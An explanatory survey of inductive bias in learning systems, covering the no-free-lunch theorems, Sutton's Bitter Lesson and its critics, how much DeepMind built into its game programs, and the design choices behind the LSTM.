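# Human Inductive Bias in Learning Architectures: How Much Is Built In, and Whether It Limits What Is Learned

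## What an inductive bias is and when it counts as built in

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer one generalisation over another that fits its training data equally well. Every system that learns from examples needs one, because examples alone don't determine what to predict in new cases. The term belongs to machine learning, where programs get most of their behaviour from data, but the people who build them still fix a good deal before any data arrive. Researchers disagree about how much of this helps and whether it limits what the program can later learn. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay that building in human ideas about thinking fails in the long run.

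Most current learning systems are neural networks, which turn numbers into other numbers. In a language model, the input numbers represent a stretch of text, and the outputs are probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. In between, each layer of the network multiplies numbers by values called weights, adds the results and applies a few simple non-linear functions. The architecture is the fixed plan that specifies which operations the network performs, in what order, and which weights are shared. The two architectures most relevant here are long short-term memory (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step, and the Transformer, which underlies most of today's language models. The Transformer lets every position in a sequence draw information from other positions through an operation called attention.

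Training means finding good weights, usually from a random start. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word, averaged over the examples, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

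### Why examples are never enough

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to explain why learning needs a bias. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A rule for which kinds taste good is a Boolean function with three yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules.

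Now suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds and all six tasted bad. Only four rules still fit, and they differ on the two kinds that the learner has not tried. Write each bowl as three digits, one per attribute, and call the untried ones 110 and 111. Take a learner that guesses "bad" for 110 and "good" for 111:

| Rule that still fits | Bowl 110 | Bowl 111 | Learner's error on the two bowls |
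|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | bad | 1/2 |
| 2 | bad | good | 0 |
| 3 | good | bad | 1 |
| 4 | good | good | 1/2 |

Any other pair of guesses gives the same four errors in a different order. Eating more of the same six bowls changes nothing.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already seen, exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible output, so counting functions never favors one output over another. Their example uses the numbers 0 to 18 as inputs and outputs, and three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone guesses that 0 goes to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit, including x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19), which sends 0 to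 9. The preference for 0 must therefore come from something other than the three observations.

### Restrictions and preferences

Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, gave the classic definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins later broadened it to any factor that influences the choice of hypothesis. Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, take a logical definition from Mitchell's later work, in which the bias is a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the training data and a new input, entails the learner's prediction.

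A bias can work in two ways, and the oatmeal example shows both. The first is restriction, which limits the rules a learner can represent. Suppose a learner can only represent rules that depend on how many of a bowl's digits are 1, not on which ones. If it has tasted 011 and 101 and both were bad, it must call 110 bad too, which also has two 1s, but 111 could still be good or bad. The learner can't represent rules 3 and 4, so if one of them is true, it will never learn that rule, however many bowls it tastes. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) addressed this problem in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposing that a system should be able to extend the language in which it describes concepts.

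A second learner can represent all 256 rules but tries them in order of length, shortest first. It settles on "never good" and drops that rule at the first good bowl. Its bias towards short rules is a preference, which evidence can overturn. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recommend preferences over restrictions for roughly this reason in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. In one demonstration, they fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. When data were scarce, it did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial, and when data were plentiful, it did at least as well as an unpenalised high-degree one.

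In real networks, a preference is harder to tell from a restriction, because gradient descent may never reach a function that the network could represent. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) trained two toy Transformers on an artificial language. One applied a single attention layer once, and the other applied the same layer three times. Both soon mastered the easy sequences. On the hard ones, the model without looping stalled early, while the looped model's accuracy rose from 44.65% to 54.72% after the 150th pass through the data. Gong and colleagues conjecture that looping reshapes the loss so that gradient descent no longer gets stuck in a broad, flat region. They may be right, but looping also changes which functions the model can compute, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate a preference from a restriction.

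### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned the tied vote into a theorem about all learners. In its simplest form it goes as follows. Take a finite set of inputs, each with one of two labels. Show a learner the correct labels of some of the inputs but not all. Count its errors only on inputs it has not seen, with every wrong label costing the same. Then average over all possible labellings, giving each the same weight. Every learner gets exactly half of them wrong:

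$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim U}\big[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12$$

Here A is the learner, S the training sample, L the error rate outside the sample, and U the uniform distribution over target functions f. Cross-validation is the standard practice of picking, from several algorithms, the one that does best on held-out data. The result implies that picking the one that does worst works equally well when performance is averaged uniformly over target functions.

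The No Free Lunch theorems depend almost entirely on weighting all problems equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that under a uniform distribution every unseen label is a fair coin flip, however many labels the learner has already seen, so assuming that distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging, that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other learner does well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, doesn't defend the uniform distribution as a description of the world either. He treats it as a mathematical tool, and takes the main lesson to be that a learner performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets. In his view, pointing out that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't answer the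 theorems, because it leaves open which learner suits those problems.

Goldblum and colleagues try to supply the missing part by measuring structure with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most one in 512 random strings can be shortened by ten bits or more, but real datasets compress heavily. So the theorem averages almost entirely over datasets that nobody will need to learn from, and a learner that favours compressible patterns can do well on a great many of the rest. As a test, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. The network predicted the labels well, even though convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, an assumption that doesn't help with tables.

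This is decent evidence that one learner can be good at many things, but it doesn't show that one learner can be the best at each. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the main non-linear functions in a small Transformer with ones tuned to a single task. Training then converged two to three times faster on addition and nested arithmetic. Few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and many of the tuned designs did worse there than the standard one. The gains on ordinary language were small but transferred much better.

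Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, raise a philosophical objection: a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation. Explaining networks' success by their preference for simple functions therefore requires a substantive assumption about the data. The objection seems to weaken the explanation more than the observation, since the labels in those tables did compress and the network did predict them.

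Learners cannot work out which problems to expect from experience alone, so they need some bias before they see any data. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as a single data point in a larger learning problem and repeat the same count. After any number of past problems, every possible next function remains equally possible. In their account, an engineer can supply the bias by giving the system access to everything she knows, but she cannot create information about data that neither she nor the system has seen.

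### Where a bias can sit

A built-in inductive bias is most visible in the architecture. Mijangos and colleagues show, for example, that plain self-attention builds in the assumption that any item in a sequence may be relevant to any other. Teney and colleagues changed only the architecture.

Initial weights also affect a network's inductive bias. Goldblum and colleagues had copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, generate strings of ten binary symbols while their weights were still random. Strings that repeat a short unit came up exponentially more often than irregular ones, and this preference was stronger in copies trained on text. Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, review similar findings that networks are biased towards simple Boolean functions. This bias disappears in what they call the chaotic limit, which large initial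 weights can push a network towards. In that limit every function is equally likely, so the learner has no basis for choosing among the functions that fit its data.

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is another source of inductive bias. When a model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and training ends at one of them. For linear models whose weights start at zero, gradient descent provably ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues call such a bias implicit, because nobody designed the algorithm to have it. Its importance in deep networks is less clear. Goldblum and colleagues attribute good generalisation mostly to the architecture, citing networks that generalise well without gradient-based training.

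The training objective carries bias whenever it scores something besides fit, as the polynomial penalty did. People usually write the objective by hand, but a program can also learn it. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 thesis, covers this approach.

Data fit awkwardly on the list. Mitchell defines a bias as something that guides learning apart from the training examples, so the examples themselves can't be one. But people decide what data to collect and how to sort them, as they did in choosing the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that collecting and sorting may itself leave simple patterns in a dataset that the machine can learn. What a network learned from earlier data also works as a bias when it is trained on a new task. Whether a bias counts as built in therefore depends on when learning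 is taken to start. The natural starting point is just before the first training example, so whatever already favours some functions over others at that point is built in.

### Three things that "human bias" can mean

People use "human bias" for a bias that humans designed, for a bias that resembles those of human minds, and for human knowledge that a network absorbed from its training text. A bias can easily fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. For example, a designer can fix an assumption that no human mind shares, and a network trained on the web will pick up opinions that no designer chose. The dispute over architectures is about the first meaning, which covers what people chose and fixed before training, though some cases are hard to classify.

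The learning rate sets how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. Suppose an engineer tries twenty values and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. That value counts as hand-designed because a person chose it before the final run and it affects which solution training reaches. But the choice took hardly any insight, and a short script could have made it. Goldblum and colleagues suggest treating the person who selects a model and the model itself as a single learner. They calculate that even if the person chose among 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, the gap between validation and test error would be less than 3.4 percentage points, with a probability above 99%. Picking one item out of 100 million takes fewer than 27 bits of information, so human choices of this kind build very little into the model.

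The data mixture is harder to classify. If a developer decides that a fifth of the training text will be computer code, the proportion is a design choice, but what the network learns from the code is absorbed. This distinction stops working when people write or filter examples to instil one particular habit, since a rule in the architecture might have had the same effect. Whether such data count as built in or absorbed is then a matter of taste.

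A network's built-in preference can resemble a human one without being designed to, as the preference for simple patterns shows. People shown 4, 8 and 11 each mapped to itself guess that 0 maps to 0, and untrained copies of GPT-2 produce repetitive output. The network's preference is built in because it precedes all training. It looks rather human, but the likeness is no evidence that anyone put it there to imitate people, and it is better described as a by-product of an architecture that people designed for other reasons. That architecture may also depend less on its designers' choices than it seems to. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open how much of the Transformer is historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. They suggest that even Plato might have found it if he had infinite computation to search for good predictors.

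## Sutton's case against building in human knowledge, and the replies

Every learner needs some bias, but its designers decide how much of their own knowledge to build in. The best-known argument for building in very little is Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that the most effective methods, by a large margin, have been general ones that can use more computation as it becomes available. The two he names are search, which tries out many possible courses of action, and learning.

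### The argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Computers improve little during a typical research project, so building in knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period computers improve enormously, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake those that rely on what their designers knew. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that the gains plateau and the knowledge eventually holds up progress. This is partly because researchers become attached to approaches they have spent years on, and partly because the added knowledge tends to complicate programs and make them harder to scale.

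Sutton's other argument does not depend on the price of computation. He holds that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex because the world is, and that simple human ideas about space, objects or symmetries will never capture them. He concludes that designers should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary ...".

Sutton draws his evidence from the history of four fields. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with a learned estimate of who was winning. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat systems that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on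 human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or standard shapes. He says modern networks have discarded all this and use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

### Objections to the history

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within a week that computation was no longer getting cheaper at the old rate. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. He also worried about power, since a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts and a human brain needs only 20. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen, in his notes on Sutton's essay, agreed that progress was slowing but guessed that computation per dollar might still grow a millionfold over the next few decades. He also thought that many organisations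 might become willing to pay millions of dollars to train a network. Some now pay far more than that, so researchers have kept getting the extra computation that Sutton's argument depends on, but bigger budgets can't make up for slower price declines forever.

Nielsen mainly objects to the word "ultimately". Sutton writes that general methods are ultimately the most effective, which could mean in five years or in a hundred, so someone choosing a method for the next decade learns little from the claim. Nielsen also calls Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, a hybrid. At its peak it evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook partial credit for controlling a file when the pawn blocking it might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders said this feature was critical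 in the second game of the 1997 match. Sutton's account of the machine as a victory of search over knowledge leaves out a lot. Nielsen guesses, admitting he has no evidence, that a system that taught itself chess from the rules alone would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

Twenty years later, such a system did win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program trained by playing against itself. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with hand-written features for things like king safety and pawn structure, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so what it had learned made up for a great deal of search as well as for the hand-written features. Generating its practice games took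 5,000 specialised chips. Nobody had comparable hardware in 1997, which makes Nielsen's guess easy to believe. Chess therefore fits Sutton's claim well, but for those two decades the hybrid was the better thing to build.

Nielsen also points to areas where human insight still works best, such as integer factoring and some physical simulations that depend on built-in symmetries. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system either. One could reply that Sutton was only talking about AI, but Nielsen thinks this reply comes close to defining AI problems as the ones Sutton's methods can solve.

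### The knowledge that stayed in

The computer scientist Shimon Whiteson replied to Sutton in 2019 that the success of search and learning depends on the human knowledge that researchers kept. His examples were convolutions, LSTMs and ReLUs (functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero). He thought the main question was which knowledge to build in, when and how. This is a good objection to how Sutton weighs the evidence. If every abandoned idea counts as a failure of human knowledge and every surviving one counts as part of a general method, no result could count in favor of human knowledge.

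Sutton's remark about vision has this problem. People designed convolutional networks to apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, so a network that learns to recognise a pattern in one corner can recognise it in another. Brooks calls this the essence of these networks, and thinks that making a network learn it from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, who concluded in 1989 that generalisation improves as more knowledge is built in.

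Brooks adds that human effort often moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. He describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he says, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise the red under different lighting. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or collect and label enough images for the network to learn to do this itself. Brooks counts both as building in knowledge, and calls it "sleight of hand" to leave such work out of the account. He says the same about designing an architecture and a training procedure for each new problem.

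He is probably right about the total effort, but Sutton's claim is narrower. A network learns about colour from labelled images, so more images can correct its mistakes. A lighting-correction stage would be a hand-designed bias, and if it is badly designed, it may stay wrong however many images the network sees.

### Knowledge of method and knowledge of content

Sutton doesn't need to deny that people built these things, because he never asked for programs with nothing built in. He wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". On this view, it is fine to build in ways of learning, but not what learning would have found. A rough test is whether a component would still make sense if the subject changed. Gradient descent and ReLUs pass because they work the same way for chess as for speech, while Deep Blue's rule about rooks is useless outside chess.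 The gates of an LSTM, which control what the network remembers as it reads, also pass, at least for sequences. So two of Whiteson's three examples are knowledge about how to learn, and Sutton can accept them without conceding much.

It is harder to say whether Sutton's argument applies to convolution. Convolution works well on photographs because an object usually stays the same object wherever it appears in the frame, which is a fact about photographs. It is also a simple idea about space and symmetry, and Sutton lists both among the things that people should stop trying to build in. He could consistently argue that more computation will make convolution unnecessary, but he doesn't say this in the essay.

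The line between method and content is also blurred for a more general reason. As the no-free-lunch theorem implies, even the most general method contains some assumption about the world. Marcus uses the theorem this way. He writes cognition as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition}=f(a,r,k,e)$$

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in formats for representation, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Marcus reads LeCun as wanting something close to that, and replies that a and r can never be zero. Sutton's distinction is hard to apply mostly because of the formats. A grid of squares makes some facts about chess much easier to learn, though it is neither a learning procedure nor a fact about chess. It seems best to treat the distinction as a matter of how many subjects an assumption holds for, from very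 many for a meta-method to one for a rule about rooks.

### What DeepMind built into its game programs

Between 2016 and 2019, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published four game-playing programs, each with less built in than the one before. They are probably the best available test of the distinction. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first, AlphaGo. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. With about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, no program can check every continuation. AlphaGo therefore used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. The move network first learned to predict the human move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. Further training against earlier versions of itself produced a stronger network, and DeepMind used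 that network's games to train the one that estimated the winner.

To choose a move, AlphaGo combined the networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many possible continuations one after another. At each position s along the way, it picks the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average result of earlier tries of that move, P is the probability the move network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c controls how much the search explores. The formula, which isn't specific to Go, gives a promising move an early try, but the move's bonus shrinks with every visit, so the search turns to other moves unless the results are good. When the search reaches a new position, it evaluates that position and updates the averages along the path. AlphaGo then played the move the search had tried most often.

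The table lists what the designers supplied to each program.

| Built in | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | yes | no | no | no |
| Hand-made Go patterns | yes | no | no | no |
| Symmetries of the Go board | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rules of the game, for use in the search | yes | yes | yes | only the legal moves in the current position |
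| Restriction to two-player, zero-sum games | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Grid-shaped input | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convolution | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus, writing before MuZero, objected that its designers had supplied everything from the tree search to the board's symmetries, and that most of them, including the former European champion Fan Hui, knew Go well. He thought AlphaGo Zero showed the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with". He noted that an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games had no built-in rules or tree search, and he suspected, without direct evidence, that DeepMind had tried it on Go and failed.

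DeepMind removed the human games first, although they had been useful. In AlphaGo's search, the network trained only to imitate people worked better than the stronger one trained further by self-play. Silver, Huang and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more diverse range of moves. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

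DeepMind next stopped using Go's symmetries. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection of the board, so every position has eight equivalent versions, and AlphaGo Zero trained on all of them. AlphaZero did not use these symmetries, because it also played chess, which doesn't have them. It still beat AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40, a result that Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) also remarks on. This shows that a program could play Go extremely well without the symmetries. It doesn't show that they had been a handicap, because the two programs differed in other ways and AlphaZero's opponent had trained for only three days, although DeepMind also had a version that had trained for much longer.

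Silver, Hubert and colleagues made a smaller but cleaner comparison. AlphaZero normally represented chess moves as a starting square plus a direction and distance, which reflects how the pieces move. When they replaced this with a plain list of possible moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical, which is roughly what Sutton would predict.

Removing the rules took more work. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave MuZero three learned functions. The first turns the observed board into a set of internal numbers. The second takes those numbers and a possible move, and produces the numbers for the situation after the move. The third uses the numbers to estimate which moves are good and who is likely to win. The search runs entirely on these internal numbers, which need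 not correspond to any real board, so it doesn't need the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games and beat the previous best program on 42 of them.

This result counts against part of Marcus's case. He had expected that handling both board games and Atari would take more built-in machinery than either did alone, and that DeepMind's programs would probably do worse with less built-in knowledge. MuZero still relied on some knowledge of the rules, though. It received the list of legal moves in the current position. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues also extended its input from the last 8 board positions to the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. That change relied on knowing that a chess game can end in a draw after a long stretch without progress.

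All four programs kept tree search, which counts as a general method because the same procedure is used for every game. How much it helps depends on the game. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches far longer than those it had trained on, but in Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move.

The programs also kept convolution. Silver, Hubert and colleagues concede that it suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns behave differently on different rows. It worked for chess anyway, so the network evidently learned to compensate for an assumption that was partly false. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a program without convolution, or something equivalent, could do as well at Go with a similar amount of training. All four programs used convolution, so they don't test that prediction.

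Nearly everything that DeepMind removed was content, and most of what it kept was method, as one would expect if Sutton's distinction is sound. Still, DeepMind found the simpler programs by starting from a more complicated one that already worked, a strategy Marcus calls "reductive". The knowledge in AlphaGo may have helped the researchers more than it helped any of the later programs, and it's hard to say whether they would have developed AlphaZero without it. The programs also needed a great deal of practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, which was possible because a computer can play and score a game in moments. Marcus warned that success at such games is weak evidence of success in other kinds of subjects. MuZero's Atari results only partly address this concern, because those games are also quick to play and come with a score.

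### Sutton on language models

Sutton and his admirers disagree about what his lesson implies for language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people had used the essay to justify building ever larger language models, since these turn huge amounts of computation into better performance. Sutton agreed that they do, but said that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

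Sutton objects to language models because their knowledge comes from people at all, which extends his original argument. In 2019 he was mainly objecting to knowledge that researchers wrote into their programs, whereas a language model learns its knowledge from data. Someone who worries only about hand-designed bias can see language models as a success for the bitter lesson, because their designers wrote in very little about grammar or facts.

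Patel suggested starting with a language model and adding learning from experience, and mentioned that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like planning, and that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", because people get locked into it. "Always" seems too strong, since DeepMind started with human games and dropped them within two years. But it did so by training a new network from scratch, so the example gives little support to Patel's plan of building on an existing model.

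Sutton was more cautious about how far the lesson applies. He called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not hold for the next 70 years. He also said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it is trained on, but that nothing in the algorithm makes that solution generalise well. This is a little too strong, since gradient descent is biased toward some solutions, such as those with small weights in linear models. When Patel asked where good generalisation comes from, Sutton answered, "The researchers did it." He explained that they try different things until they find a representation that generalises well, and that the field has very few automated techniques for doing this. Whiteson and Brooks had made much the same point against him in 2019.

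## The design choices in the LSTM

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is probably the best-documented case of researchers deriving a built-in bias by analysis. In his 1991 thesis, Sepp Hochreiter explained why the recurrent networks of the time could not learn from distant events. The LSTM's central component follows almost directly from that explanation. Several other parts do not follow from it, and researchers have spent much of the time since finding out which of them the LSTM needs.

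### The vanishing gradient

A plain recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, and at each step computes a new state from the old one and the current input x:

$$h_t=\tanh(Wx_t+Rh_{t-1}+b)$$

W, R and b hold the weights, which are the same at every step, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Suppose the first word of a text matters for a prediction 100 words later. To learn this, gradient descent has to calculate how a small change in the early state would alter the later loss. It works backwards through the sequence, multiplying the effect by another factor at each step. If every factor is 0.9, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of the effect is left after 100 steps. If every factor is 1.1, the effect grows about 14,000-fold. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explain that learning takes far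 too long when the effect shrinks like this and can become unstable when it grows.

For a single unit, the factor is a connection weight times the slope of the unit's squashing function. Many networks at the time used the logistic function, whose output lies between 0 and 1 and whose slope never exceeds 0.25. The factor therefore stays below 1 unless the weight is larger than 4. Even larger weights don't generally help, because they push the unit onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope shrinks faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it magnifies the signals from near and distant events equally.

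Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, add that the gradient as a whole need not be small, because the part that comes from recent inputs stays large. The network therefore learns short-range patterns and misses long-range ones, which gives plain recurrent networks a strong, unintended bias towards recent inputs. Exploding gradients are easier to deal with, since one can cap the gradient's size.

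### From the analysis to the gates

To make the factor exactly 1, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used a linear unit connected to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0. Such a unit keeps its value from one step to the next. They called it the constant error carousel.

The memory cell works badly on its own because the same incoming weight has to store some inputs and ignore others, and the same outgoing weight has to pass on the stored value at some steps and hold it back at others. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added an input gate and an output gate to solve this. At every step, the network computes a number between 0 and 1 for each gate. The input gate multiplies what enters the cell by its number, and the output gate does the same to what leaves.

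In one of their tests, a network saw one of two symbols, then a run of other symbols, and then had to produce the first symbol. A plain recurrent network succeeded in seven of nine trials when the gap was 4 steps, and in none when it was 10. The LSTM succeeded every time with a gap of 100. In a harder version, it succeeded with a gap of 1,000 steps and hundreds of different distracting symbols at random positions.

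The 1997 design had no forget gate. The network could add to a cell but could not clear it, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noticed that a cell's value tends to drift away when its inputs mostly have the same sign. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that the LSTM failed on continual versions of standard test problems. They added a forget gate, which multiplies the cell's old contents, and the network then solved these problems easily. The usual equations today are:

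$$\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(W_fx_t+R_fh_{t-1}+b_f) &&\text{forget gate}\\
i_t&=\sigma(W_ix_t+R_ih_{t-1}+b_i) &&\text{input gate}\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_ox_t+R_oh_{t-1}+b_o) &&\text{output gate}\\
z_t&=\tanh(W_zx_t+R_zh_{t-1}+b_z) &&\text{new content}\\
c_t&=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot z_t &&\text{cell state}\\
h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t) &&\text{output}
\end{aligned}$$

Here σ is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a cell holds 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new content is 0.8, then the cell's new value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2.

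The network adds new content to the old instead of recomputing the whole state, so the gradient flowing back along the cell is multiplied at each step by the forget gate's value. If that value is 0.999, about 90% of the gradient survives 100 steps. Jozefowicz and colleagues point out that the additive update doesn't enable the network to represent anything new. In the terms used earlier, it is a preference rather than a restriction, and it changes which functions gradient descent finds. The forget gate also relaxed a restriction by letting the network override the weight of 1.0 that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had fixed.

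### What the design assumes

An LSTM reads its input in order, which builds in the assumptions that order matters and that the past is enough to interpret the present. The second assumption is often false for speech and handwriting, so people commonly run another LSTM backwards over the same sequence. Using the same weights at every step implies that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs, much as convolution does for images. The additive update builds in the assumption that information stays relevant until the input indicates otherwise.

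The cell state also has a fixed size, so everything the network will need later has to fit into the same few hundred or few thousand numbers, however long the sequence gets. This assumption is the hardest to overcome by training, because a network can learn to erase more often or to track its position in a sequence, but training doesn't enlarge the cell state.

### Two tests of the design in 2015

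By 2015 LSTMs were among the best systems for handwriting, speech and translation, but it wasn't clear that the cell needed all its parts. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard version with eight variants, each with one change. Their standard version included peepholes, extra connections that let the gates read the cell's contents directly. They tried each design with 200 random combinations of learning rate, network size and other settings on each of three tasks: classifying speech sounds, transcribing handwriting, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. The 5,400 runs took about 15 years of processor time. The table compares the best tenth of each variant's runs with the best tenth of the standard LSTM's, and "worse" means a statistically significant difference.

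| Change | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| Remove the tanh applied to the cell's contents | worse | worse | worse |
| Remove the input gate | worse | worse | no clear change |
| Remove the output gate | worse | worse | no clear change |
| Remove the tanh applied to new content | worse | worse | no clear change |
| Merge the input and forget gates | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
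| Remove the peepholes | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Add connections between the gates | no clear change | no clear change | worse |

No change produced a significant improvement. The connections between gates, part of the 1997 design, had since fallen out of use, apparently with good reason. Greff and colleagues also found that the learning rate explained more than two thirds of the variation in test performance across settings. Someone who compares two designs without tuning each could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

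Jozefowicz and colleagues instead had a program redesign the cell. The program kept a list of the 100 best designs so far, starting with only the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014 that has no separate cell state and merges the input and forget gates. It repeatedly picked a design from the list and changed it at random, for instance by replacing a multiplication with an addition. It first tested each new design on repeating a sequence of five letters. If the design passed, the program tested it on arithmetic with irrelevant letters scattered among the digits, then on predicting characters in artificial XML, and finally on predicting words in English text. A design's score was its worst result relative to the GRU, so it needed to do well on every task to score well.

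The program tried about 10,000 designs, of which 1,000 passed the first test, and 230,000 combinations of designs and settings. The best design it found beat the standard LSTM on all three tasks, with an accuracy of 92% against 89% on arithmetic. But the top three designs all closely resembled the GRU, and none consistently beat both designs the search started from. When Jozefowicz and colleagues trained larger language models with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, the LSTM did best. They concluded that much better designs, if they exist, are "not trivial to find". Their conclusion applies only to designs of the same general kind. Every candidate had to turn an old state and one new input into a new state of the same size, so the program could not have found the Transformer.

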